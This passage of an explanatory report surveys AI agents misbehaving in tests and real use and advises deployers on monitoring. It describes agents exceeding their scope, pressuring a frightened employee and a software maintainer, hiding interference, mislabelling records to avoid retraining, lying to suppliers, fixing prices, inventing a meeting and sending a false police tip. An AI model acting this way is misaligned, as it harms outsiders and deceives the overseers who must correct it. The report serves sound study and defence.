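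### Other pressure and harm in the 2026 tests

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues tested 14 models from six developers for new kinds of misconduct. They didn't repeat the blackmail test, so their results don't show whether other developers' models have improved as much as Claude has.

One case involved pressure without a threat. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 worked at a simulated AI company that appeared to have published a misleading safety result. The agent complained to management, who told it to drop the matter. When the company's systems blocked it from writing to outsiders, it turned to a junior employee who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her the evidence, kept her informed of what was at stake and drafted a message to researchers at other companies, which she posted. The agent never threatened her and told her several times that she didn't have to act, so this wasn't coercion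 in the sense used here. But a search for threats would miss this case, even though the agent steered a frightened employee into disclosing company information.

In another scenario, agents could secretly alter an experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In 12 runs it wrote that it might be in a test, and it concealed its interference in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. The samples are small, but the model did not appear to behave better when it suspected a test.

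Users can also ask an agent to do harm. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. Rivasseau tested a more extreme request, in which a chief executive asked an agent to delete messages that revealed fraud and an attack on an employee. Seven of 16 models complied in all ten runs, while four never did. The deployer's choice of model can therefore matter a great deal when a user has bad intentions, although ten runs of one prompt are weak evidence for choosing one.

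A second AI model may not catch such conduct. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records of an agent that had refused an order. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the consequence was reversed, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. With the first instructions, a stricter definition of the labels cut the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then often gave no valid label.

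### Legal threats from a simulated vending business

An agent with no secret to use for blackmail can still threaten someone because it has the facts wrong. This happened in Vending-Bench, a test from the testing company Andon Labs. Vending-Bench has no real customers or suppliers, unlike Project Vend, which involves a real shop.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. Another AI model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

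Many failures began when the agent treated an order as delivered on the morning it was due, although the goods might arrive later that day. It then failed to restock the machine and looked for someone to blame. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, found nothing and accused the supplier of taking the money without sending the goods. They arrived soon afterwards, but Haiku didn't check again. It emailed the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order that had cost $272.50. It signed the emails "John Johnson", so a real supplier might not have realised that they came from software.

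Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer on average, also had a run that failed. It declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found almost no relationship between agents' failures and their limited memory filling up.

For the wholesaler, this is a more familiar danger than blackmail over an affair. An accounts agent that overlooks a payment could send the café owner a series of increasingly hostile demands, each based on the last. It could do this without knowing a secret or being threatened with replacement. Better stock or payment checks would prevent some of these threats, but they would not have helped Kyle Johnson.

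Newer models run the business much better, and the problems that Andon Labs reports have shifted towards deception and misuse of market power. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Using supplies this way can amount to coercion, for instance if an agent threatens to cut off a rival's stock unless it raises its prices.

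Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often, but a deployer can't assume that the next version of a model will behave better than the last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

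Claude Opus 5 then competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, as Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 made the most money, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* lists broken agreements, false claims to suppliers and threats in business emails among its tactics. Without the wording of those emails, we can't tell whether the threats resembled Haiku's tirades or were ordinary warnings that the agent would buy elsewhere. The article also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation.

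The instructions in these competitions can also encourage ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes a system prompt under which underperforming agents would be shut down. Few businesses would threaten an accounts agent with shutdown, but many might tell it to maximise the money it collects.

### Pressure on a real software maintainer

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) approached real people. The institute was measuring how well AI models could solve computer-security challenges, and had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Across ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's intended scope.

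In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to try to pressure a software maintainer into accepting harmful code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

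Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour the test's design explains. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents going rogue obscures the human decisions behind such events. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, replied in effect that similar behaviour keeps appearing across developers that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

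Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the 21% to an accounts agent, which nobody has asked to break into anything. AISI also admits that some faulty prompts made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, and that it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

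The technical report, in a passage that Willison quotes, leaves it unclear whether the agent recognised that the maintainer was real. The maintainer had to deal with the false identities either way. An agent that mistakes a real setting for a test can still harm people.

### Applying a test result to a business's own agent

A test estimates how often an agent misbehaves in a situation researchers created. A business also needs to know how often that situation arises in its own work. The expected number of threats is the number of runs, times the share of runs that contain the situation, times the rate of threats in those runs.

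Suppose the wholesaler's agent does 50,000 runs a year and, to use an invented figure, one in 10,000 contains both a damaging secret and a strong reason to use it, which makes five such runs a year. The wholesaler should then expect about five blackmail emails a year at a blackmail rate of 96%, or about one every three years at 7%. These tests can't measure how often such runs really occur. The calculation also leaves out threats with other causes, such as a misread payment.

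The rate within the situation may not carry over either, because it was measured for a particular model with particular instructions and tools. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by their results, because they refined their scenarios against some models more than others. A model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would elicit the behaviour.

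Small samples add further uncertainty. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario and used the Wilson 95% interval, a standard range for expressing uncertainty. If none of *n* runs shows the behaviour, the top of that range is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). For 20 runs, this is about 16%, so a model that never misbehaved in the test could still do so in about one in six runs of the same scenario.

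Comparisons within one model are often more useful than the rates themselves, because researchers can change one thing, keep the rest fixed, and see what makes the behaviour more or less likely. The drop from 96% to 37% suggests that a written prohibition is worth including but shouldn't be the only safeguard. The wholesaler can't use these figures to predict its own rate with the same prohibition.

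The wholesaler could test a copy of its agent that has the same model, system prompt and tools but deals with invented customers. The test should include disputed invoices, missing payments, embarrassing information and news that the company plans to replace the agent. Someone should read the agent's messages for pressure and lies as well as threats. The copy must have no way to reach real people, a condition AISI's set-up failed to meet. A handful of runs would miss rare threats here too, and any change to the model or the instructions would require a new test.

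## What has been recorded in real use

Researchers can't repeat an incident in real use as they can a test, and the public often learns of it from a few sentences in a news story. Two cases have enough published detail to follow from beginning to end. One happened in an office shop in 2025, the other on an internal forum at Meta in March 2026.

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. It was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The system prompt told the agent that it owned the business, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office chat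 service. It could also message Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly posed as its wholesalers. The goods and customers were real, but the customers were Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent's replies became irritable and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes,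 and the agent tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended on 1 April, when the agent invented an explanation based on the date. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, at which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

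Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It acknowledges that parts of the set-up misled the agent, which had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Anthropic makes no predictions from a single case, but warns that such behaviour could distress the customers and colleagues of a real agent. The model is long out of date, and Anthropic and Andon Labs have since changed the set-up for a second phase.

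The message about restocking, which Anthropic calls a threat, probably isn't one in the sense used here, because a customer who goes elsewhere leaves the supplier no worse off than if they had never been in touch. The rest of the episode was plainly erratic. The invented meeting should worry an investigator most, because anyone who relied on the agent's notes would have concluded that Anthropic's staff had played a prank. The agent log would show the agent writing that note, but no meeting.

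For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. This failure was less dramatic, but it could have cost a real business more. If the wholesaler's agent did the same in a reminder, the café owner would reasonably suspect fraud.

### The forum answer at Meta

The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee then followed the flawed advice, and for over two hours engineers could see large amounts of data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. On the four-level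 scale given earlier, 1 is the lowest, so anyone who passes on a severity number should say which scale it comes from.

The agent posted without permission, which was an uninstructed action, and its advice was wrong, which was a plain error. An employee then followed the advice and exposed the data. An approval rule for forum posts would have prevented the unauthorised post, but the employee could have followed the same advice if the agent had given it privately. Only a check on the employee's change would have reliably prevented the exposure.

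Meta confirmed the incident and told The Information that "no user data was mishandled", which doesn't rule out that someone saw user data. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent goes off script* notes that Meta has published no detailed account, and gives a different version of events in which the post itself gave anyone who came across it access to the data. The Information's version deserves more weight because its reporter saw the internal documents.

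Details also changed as databases repeated the story. The Information had compared the in-house tool to OpenClaw, the agent software in the inbox case. The explanation in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) instead calls the tool "Meta's OpenClaw". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* keeps the comparison, describing the agent as "purportedly similar to OpenClaw".

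### METR's catalogue

METR collected its 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions for a report on risks in February and March 2026, and has added to the collection since. The cases come from three places:

- Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and, after a quick review, kept the most interesting.
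- Twenty-four come from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of these and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
- Two come from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. At least 18 of the 44, or 41%, did not.

The agent both overreached and deceived someone in 25 cases. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a case in which an agent erased the evidence would probably never have reached the catalogue. METR says that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

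The catalogue also can't be used to compare developers, because a company that published and shared nothing would appear to have no cases. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, and 13 of them concern a single model, Mythos Preview, but Anthropic may have published more about its agents' misconduct than its competitors did.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count

The largest collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the people an AI system works for. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their only source was X, formerly Twitter, and they worked in four steps:

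1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. For a 5, a post needs clear evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour that is harder to explain as an ordinary mistake than as scheming or something related to it.
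4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Most of these incidents, 516 of the 698, had the lowest qualifying score of 5. Another 152 scored 6, and 29 scored 7. Only the hostile blog post about the matplotlib volunteer scored 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to cover each kind of behaviour, whereas nearly all of the 183,420 posts were irrelevant. If the model wrongly passed only 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, it would produce about 370 false cases, or about 40% of the 895 cases. The check is too small to rule this out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can't reliably tell a genuine screenshot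 from a forged one.

Some events also appear more than once. The study counts five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents. Two describe the same deleted database, two describe the same erased codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several agents. The database deletion had made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. Errors like these may not change the total much.

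Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. The serious exceptions included an agent that deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work, and another that caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that poor understanding of instructions could explain the worst cases just as well as scheming. The cause matters less to a deployer than to a researcher, because the students' work would have been lost in either case.

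The Centre has continued its count, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 so far in 2026. The 1,664 can't be added to the 698 because both totals include the first months of the year. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. In one of the less technical cases, at an Australian gym, a member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent apologised but couldn't undo the change.

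### Two incident databases

The AI Incident Database draws heavily on news reports. Its titles are full of words like "reportedly" and "allegedly", and readers tend to drop these words when they repeat the titles. The database's page *AI agent systems* shows how many reports it holds for each case: 34 for a Chinese state-linked espionage campaign that used Claude Code, three for PocketOS, two for the Meta forum incident, and one for the Meta director's inbox. Yet the inbox case accounts for 112 of the 895 posts in the Centre's data. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how serious a case was, or even to how widely people discussed it.

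The OECD's monitor also works from news articles. It labels them as incidents, hazards or "complementary information", which means useful context without a new event. The labelling isn't always consistent. In the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), which deals with laboratory research, one article about the findings is labelled a hazard and another complementary information.

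The monitor's entries also vary in how many cases they cover. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry about the Centre's study of nearly 700 cases, so counting entries gives that study the same weight as one incident of an emptied inbox.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. They attribute this to its dependence on news coverage, which favours novel or emotional stories and measurable harm. This is plausible, but part of the gap comes from different aims. Many of the Centre's cases, such as an agent falsely claiming to have fixed a bug, may not have involved the kind of harm the database is meant to record.

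### The survey of UK firms

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) is a TechRadar article about a survey. According to the headline, the agents also affected the firms' business or customers. TechRadar tags the article with Dataiku, which sells AI software, so the figure probably comes from a company with an interest in the subject.

The survey result can't be true of UK firms in general. According to the ONS, only about a third of businesses with ten or more employees use AI at all, and a firm without AI can't have a rogue agent. The survey must have covered a narrower group, perhaps large firms that already use agents. The result also depends on what respondents understood by "rogue", which could include anything from a wrong invoice to a deleted database.

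Even if a figure of this kind were accurate, misconduct could still be very rare. Suppose every firm's agents did 50,000 runs a year, like the wholesaler's, and one run in 72,000 went wrong. About half the firms would then have at least one incident within a year.

### How many cases contain a threat

The published material doesn't show how many recorded cases contain a threat to a person, because none of the collections has a category for threats. METR scores overreach and deception. The Centre scores harm from none to catastrophic, but its scale doesn't distinguish frightening a person from losing a file. The Centre's published search terms include "threatened" and "coerce" but not "blackmail", although a post about blackmail could still have matched a word like "scary". A researcher with access to the full data could count the cases involving threats by reading the 698 summaries and METR's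 case descriptions.

The published examples and titles allow a rough check for threats. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe 26 different incidents in their table of examples. Most involve agents that exceeded their permissions or misled their users, and three involve deleting files or emails. None contains a clear threat. The nearest is the matplotlib post, where the harm came before any threat. The 26 aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a maximum rate of threats among the other 672.

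Sorting 49 of the titles on the AI Incident Database's page for agent systems gives this result:

| What the title describes | Titles |
|---|---|
| An attack that people apparently made with an agent, or by tricking one | 16 |
| Deletion or attempted deletion of data | 10 |
| An agent that went beyond the limits of a test | 10 |
| Disclosure of private data or credentials | 4 |
| Something else, such as an unauthorised purchase | 9 |

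Some of these placements are matters of judgement. Four of the 16 attacks concern extortion or ransomware, which involve threats, but criminals were behind them. No title describes a threat that an agent made without instructions, though titles can leave a lot out. For example, the title for the UK AI Security Institute's tests mentions "unsanctioned actions" but not the pressure on a software maintainer.

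Some of the other titles describe harm to individuals without a threat, including two incidents that could each be more frightening than a hostile email. In one, an Anthropic agent reportedly sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. In the other, Meta's Muse agent reportedly gave out a seller's home address and arranged for someone to turn up there.

The Centre's study describes no case of an agent blackmailing an engineer, although Daily AI Bites' *THEY'RE LYING TO YOU* says it does. The claim closely resembles Anthropic's laboratory test, in which the blackmail target was originally an engineer, so the website may have confused that test with the Centre's cases.

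The lack of recorded threats is only weak evidence that agents don't make them, because these collections are especially likely to miss threats to outsiders. If the wholesaler's agent threatened the café owner, the case wouldn't appear in a developer's system card unless the developer found out. If she posted about it on X, the post would have to mention AI to enter the Centre's data, and she may not know that an AI agent wrote to her. She also lacks a transcript of the agent at work, and posts without one score 0 under the Centre's instructions. Deleted files are much easier to record, because the person who loses them is often the user, who has the agent's output on the screen.

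### Why nobody can give a rate

None of these collections includes the number of agent runs in which something could have gone wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Readers see only the number of recorded cases, which is the number of runs multiplied by the share of runs with an incident, the share of incidents that someone notices, and the share of noticed incidents that become public.

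The Centre's monthly count of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. An increase in general complaints about AI is unlikely to explain this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that negative posts about AI grew by a factor of only 1.3, while the share of screened posts that scored at least 5 tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. But these checks don't account for greater use of agents, and developers released several widely used agent products during those months, including OpenClaw. If the number of runs tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise by a factor of 4.8 with no change in how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method can't separate these causes. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because confidentiality stops many professionals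 from posting.

Companies decide how much of the rest to disclose. Anthropic described its shop at length, while Meta confirmed an incident that a journalist had already uncovered, so these accounts can't be used to compare the two companies' records.

Press attention distorts the totals further, because the same few cases appear in several sources. The emptied inbox is in the Centre's data, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, so adding their totals would count it three times. The matplotlib post and the gym waiting list are both in the Centre's data and the AI Incident Database.

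Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says the Centre's data is partial but that no comprehensive public alternative exists. The Centre wants AI companies to monitor for serious incidents and disclose them, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That would improve the count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the companies to disclose how many runs they had monitored.

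## Monitoring agents so that threats are noticed

No public collection gives a rate of incidents, but a deployer can work one out for its own agents by counting their runs and the incidents it notices. To notice incidents, it needs a monitor, which is a rule, a program or a second AI model that reads agent logs and flags some of them for a person. The wholesaler has to set this up before the café owner complains, since nobody can log a run that has finished. Even a large developer can be slow to notice what its agents do, as Anthropic was in the summer of 2026.

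### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The agent's instructions banned purchases, log-ins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they didn't rule out submitting forms in general.

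The police website's spam filter caught the tip, so investigators never saw it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police first learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them it had discovered the incident on 28 September.

TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, which matches the dates in the police statement. The police heard about it nine days later, 81 days after it was sent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirms that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations involved, so the police are the source for identifying this case.

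A search for hostile language would have missed the tip because it contained no threat, even though it could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police hadn't seen the tip, so they couldn't complain about it. A rule that flagged every form sent to an outside website would have caught it if someone had read the flag.

Anthropic has since added automatic detection. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the detection blocked all the episodes Anthropic had described. But Anthropic already knew about those episodes when it ran the check. The result doesn't show whether the detection would catch an unfamiliar mistake, or how many harmless actions it would block.

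### Agents, owners and scope

The wholesaler should start by listing its agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, recommends an inventory of every AI model in use, with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. TechRadar's article, by the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the American definition, adds what each agent can access. A small business can keep this list in a spreadsheet. It should include agents that staff have set up themselves, which may turn up in expense claims or among the apps with access to the company mailbox.

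Each agent needs its own account. If the accounts agent uses the clerk's, the mail server will record its reminders under the clerk's name, and nobody can tell from that record which of them wrote the line about the landlord. TechRadar's article recommends short-lived credentials that the business can revoke. With these, the wholesaler could also cut off the agent without locking out the clerk.

Someone should test what each agent can actually reach. When Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were online because of a misunderstanding with a partner. An inventory based on the same belief would have wrongly listed the models as offline.

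The next step is to write down what each agent may do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells organisations to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. A list of permissions is safer than a list of prohibitions, which works only if its author thinks of everything to prohibit. The Philadelphia instructions show this weakness. The accounts agent might be allowed to email a customer, at an address in the customer database, about invoices in that customer's name, and need approval for anything else.

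Where possible, the software should also enforce the scope. A mail tool can reject an address that isn't in the database, whatever the model outputs. A written instruction is less reliable. In another test described in the iXBT article, Haiku 4.5 repeatedly submitted a form despite instructions to stop before the final confirmation, apparently because it expected one more screen.

The scope should also limit what the agent's messages can say. For example, it could allow reminders to mention interest but not the customer's landlord, family or staff. With that rule made explicit, the wholesaler could say plainly that the email to the café owner broke a limit on the agent's task. This was doubtful under the American definition while the rule was only implicit.

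### What to log and how long to keep it

Official guidance on logs hasn't caught up with agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change to support AI incidents, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide. Until then, a deployer can use this list:

- **Inputs.** Save every text that reached the model, including incoming emails and web pages.
- **Outputs.** Include drafts that nobody sent and any written reasoning that the business receives.
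- **Tool calls.** Record the full details, the result and the time of each.
- **Refused actions.** A long run of blocked calls may mean that the agent is looking for a way round a limit.
- **Approvals and edits.** Note who approved a message and whether they changed it.
- **Model version.** Record the exact version, since two versions can behave differently under the same name.
- **System prompt version.** Keep every old version, with the dates when it was in force.
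- **Settings.** These include the temperature and the agent's permissions at the time.
- **Run number.** Print it in the footer of each outgoing message, so that a complaint leads straight to the right run.

A business without such a log will probably overreact when something goes wrong. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assumes that incidents are inevitable and classifies AI systems by whether people can observe them and whether people can control them. It calls a system that people can control but not observe "Limited Observation", and warns that this leads to excessive countermeasures. For example, if the wholesaler could switch its agents off but not see which of them had written to the café owner, it would have to stop them all, including those that had done nothing wrong.

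The agent must not be able to change its own log. Even an agent that nobody suspects of hiding anything could delete the log by mistake if it has permission to tidy up old files. The program that runs the agent should write the log and store it under an account the agent has no password for. Records from other systems, such as the mail server's record of what it sent, add protection.

How long to keep logs depends on how late incidents come to light. TechRadar's article notes that many companies keep them for 90 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that a Gemini model had breached three companies. With 90-day logs, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to save their records when Anthropic called, and the companies in Google's case would already have lost theirs.

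SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a longer delay, this time in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic disclosed a January 2026 break-in more than seven months later, and only after a second search of its records. It would be reasonable to keep the basic record of which agent did what, when and to whom for a year. The full text contains far more personal information, so six months may be a better compromise for that.

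### Where to watch

A threat can leave traces in four places, each with its own blind spot.

| Place | What it is good for | What it can miss | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing messages | The wording of threats, and unexpected recipients | Harm without words, such as a cancelled delivery | Before the message leaves, if the software holds it |
| Tool calls | Actions outside the scope, and repeated attempts after a refusal | A threat in an ordinary email, unless the monitor reads the text | Before or during the action |
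| Records of the systems the agent acts on | What actually changed, under which account | The agent's instructions and the reason for the change | Usually minutes or hours later |
| Complaints from recipients | How a message affected someone, and threats that every monitor missed | Messages that nobody saw or recognised as an agent's | Days later, or never |

To catch threats, the wholesaler should first monitor agents' outgoing messages, because it can block a threatening message before anyone reads it. It should then add monitoring of tool calls, because an agent may coerce people through harm it has already done, without writing anything hostile in its messages.

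NIST, NSA and CISA cover detection in practices 3 and 4. Practice 3 is about monitoring for unexpected activity. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it, an organisation should define each agent's boundaries and then watch the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Monitoring should cover the agent's steps, reasoning and outputs, and some of it should happen in real time.

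The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that they reveal an agent that has gone beyond its access limits. The wholesaler could put an invented customer, with an email address that belongs to the manager, in a part of the database that the accounts agent has no reason to open. Any message to that address would be a clear sign of trouble, and false alarms would be rare.

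Under Practice 4, agents shouldn't have access to the monitoring or its logs, and people should attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. Because monitors can be fooled, the agencies also advise assuming that any output a monitor reads might contain an attack on it.

TechRadar's article objects that practice 3 leaves out the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. This is a fair point for a deployer. The wholesaler may rent its agent from a software firm and be unable to see the model or the computer it runs on, but it still has the records of its own mail server and customer database. Those records won't contain the agent's instructions, so the contract should give the wholesaler access to the full log. The author's company sells security monitoring, but a business can follow the advice at little cost by using records it already has.

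Complaints are the only way to catch some threats, but they are unreliable. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three companies Claude broke into hadn't noticed. A person who receives a frightening email will notice it, but may pay or keep quiet instead of complaining.

Both guides recommend a way to receive reports. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for affected third parties, which suits the café owner better than the industry guide's "user complaints", because she isn't a user. She'll also call about a nasty letter from accounts rather than report an AI incident. The Japanese guide notes that, in general, people often can't identify incidents as AI-related when they happen. The staff who answer the phone therefore need to know which messages come from agents. Replies to those messages should also reach a person, or the agent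 may handle a complaint about itself.

### How a baseline makes "erratic" measurable

To call an agent's behaviour erratic, a deployer has to know the agent's task and how it usually behaves. The written scope describes the task, and the deployer's baseline measurements, collected before anything went wrong, show the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose the accounts agent writes to 150 customers on a typical working day. After 40 working days, the wholesaler has 6,000 records of how many emails one customer received in one day. The number was one or two in 5,994 of them and three in the other six. An alarm set at three emails would have gone off about once every seven working days, which a busy manager might find tiresome. An alarm set at four would never have gone off. If the agent then started sending the café owner forty emails in one night, that alarm would go off before the fifth.

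Other useful measures are the number of refused actions per day, the share of messages sent outside office hours, the number of new recipients, the value of credits issued and the tools used in each run. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, the tools varied less than the wording, so a new tool in a routine task is a better warning sign than an unusual phrase.

A baseline goes out of date when the business changes the model, the system prompt or the tools, which is partly why the log needs version numbers. If the baseline only covers quiet weeks, ordinary month-end activity can look like a crisis. A deployer should also read some of the runs that went into the baseline, because an agent's rudeness to customers will look normal if it has been rude from the start.

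Baselines are weak at finding threats. A single email about a landlord doesn't change any of the daily totals, so the wholesaler needs a monitor that reads what the agent writes.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that looks accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a large company's agents do 200,000 runs a month, four of which contain a real threat. The company's monitor catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs. These numbers are invented, but real threats are probably rare in most businesses.

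If agents do 200,000 runs a month and four of them contain a threat, a monitor that catches 95% of threats and flags 0.5% of harmless runs will catch 3.8 threats on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is *cp*/(*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of runs with a threat, *c* is the share of threats that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Here that is about 0.4%, or one alarm in 264. Someone who has dismissed 200 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too. At five minutes each, the false alarms also take about 83 hours a month to read, roughly half of one person's job.

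If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of runs and still caught 95% of threats, there would be about 20 false alarms a month and one alarm in six would be real. For rare events, lowering the false-flag rate reduces the workload of the person reviewing the alarms far more than any other change. The company is unlikely to get this improvement without a trade-off, but it has several ways to come close.

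| Arrangement | Threats caught per month | False alarms per month | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all runs | 3.8 of 4 | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| Make the monitor stricter, so that it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 2.8 of 4 | 20 | Under 2 hours |
| Monitor only the 20,000 runs that send a message to an outsider | 3.8 of 4 | 100 | About 8 hours |
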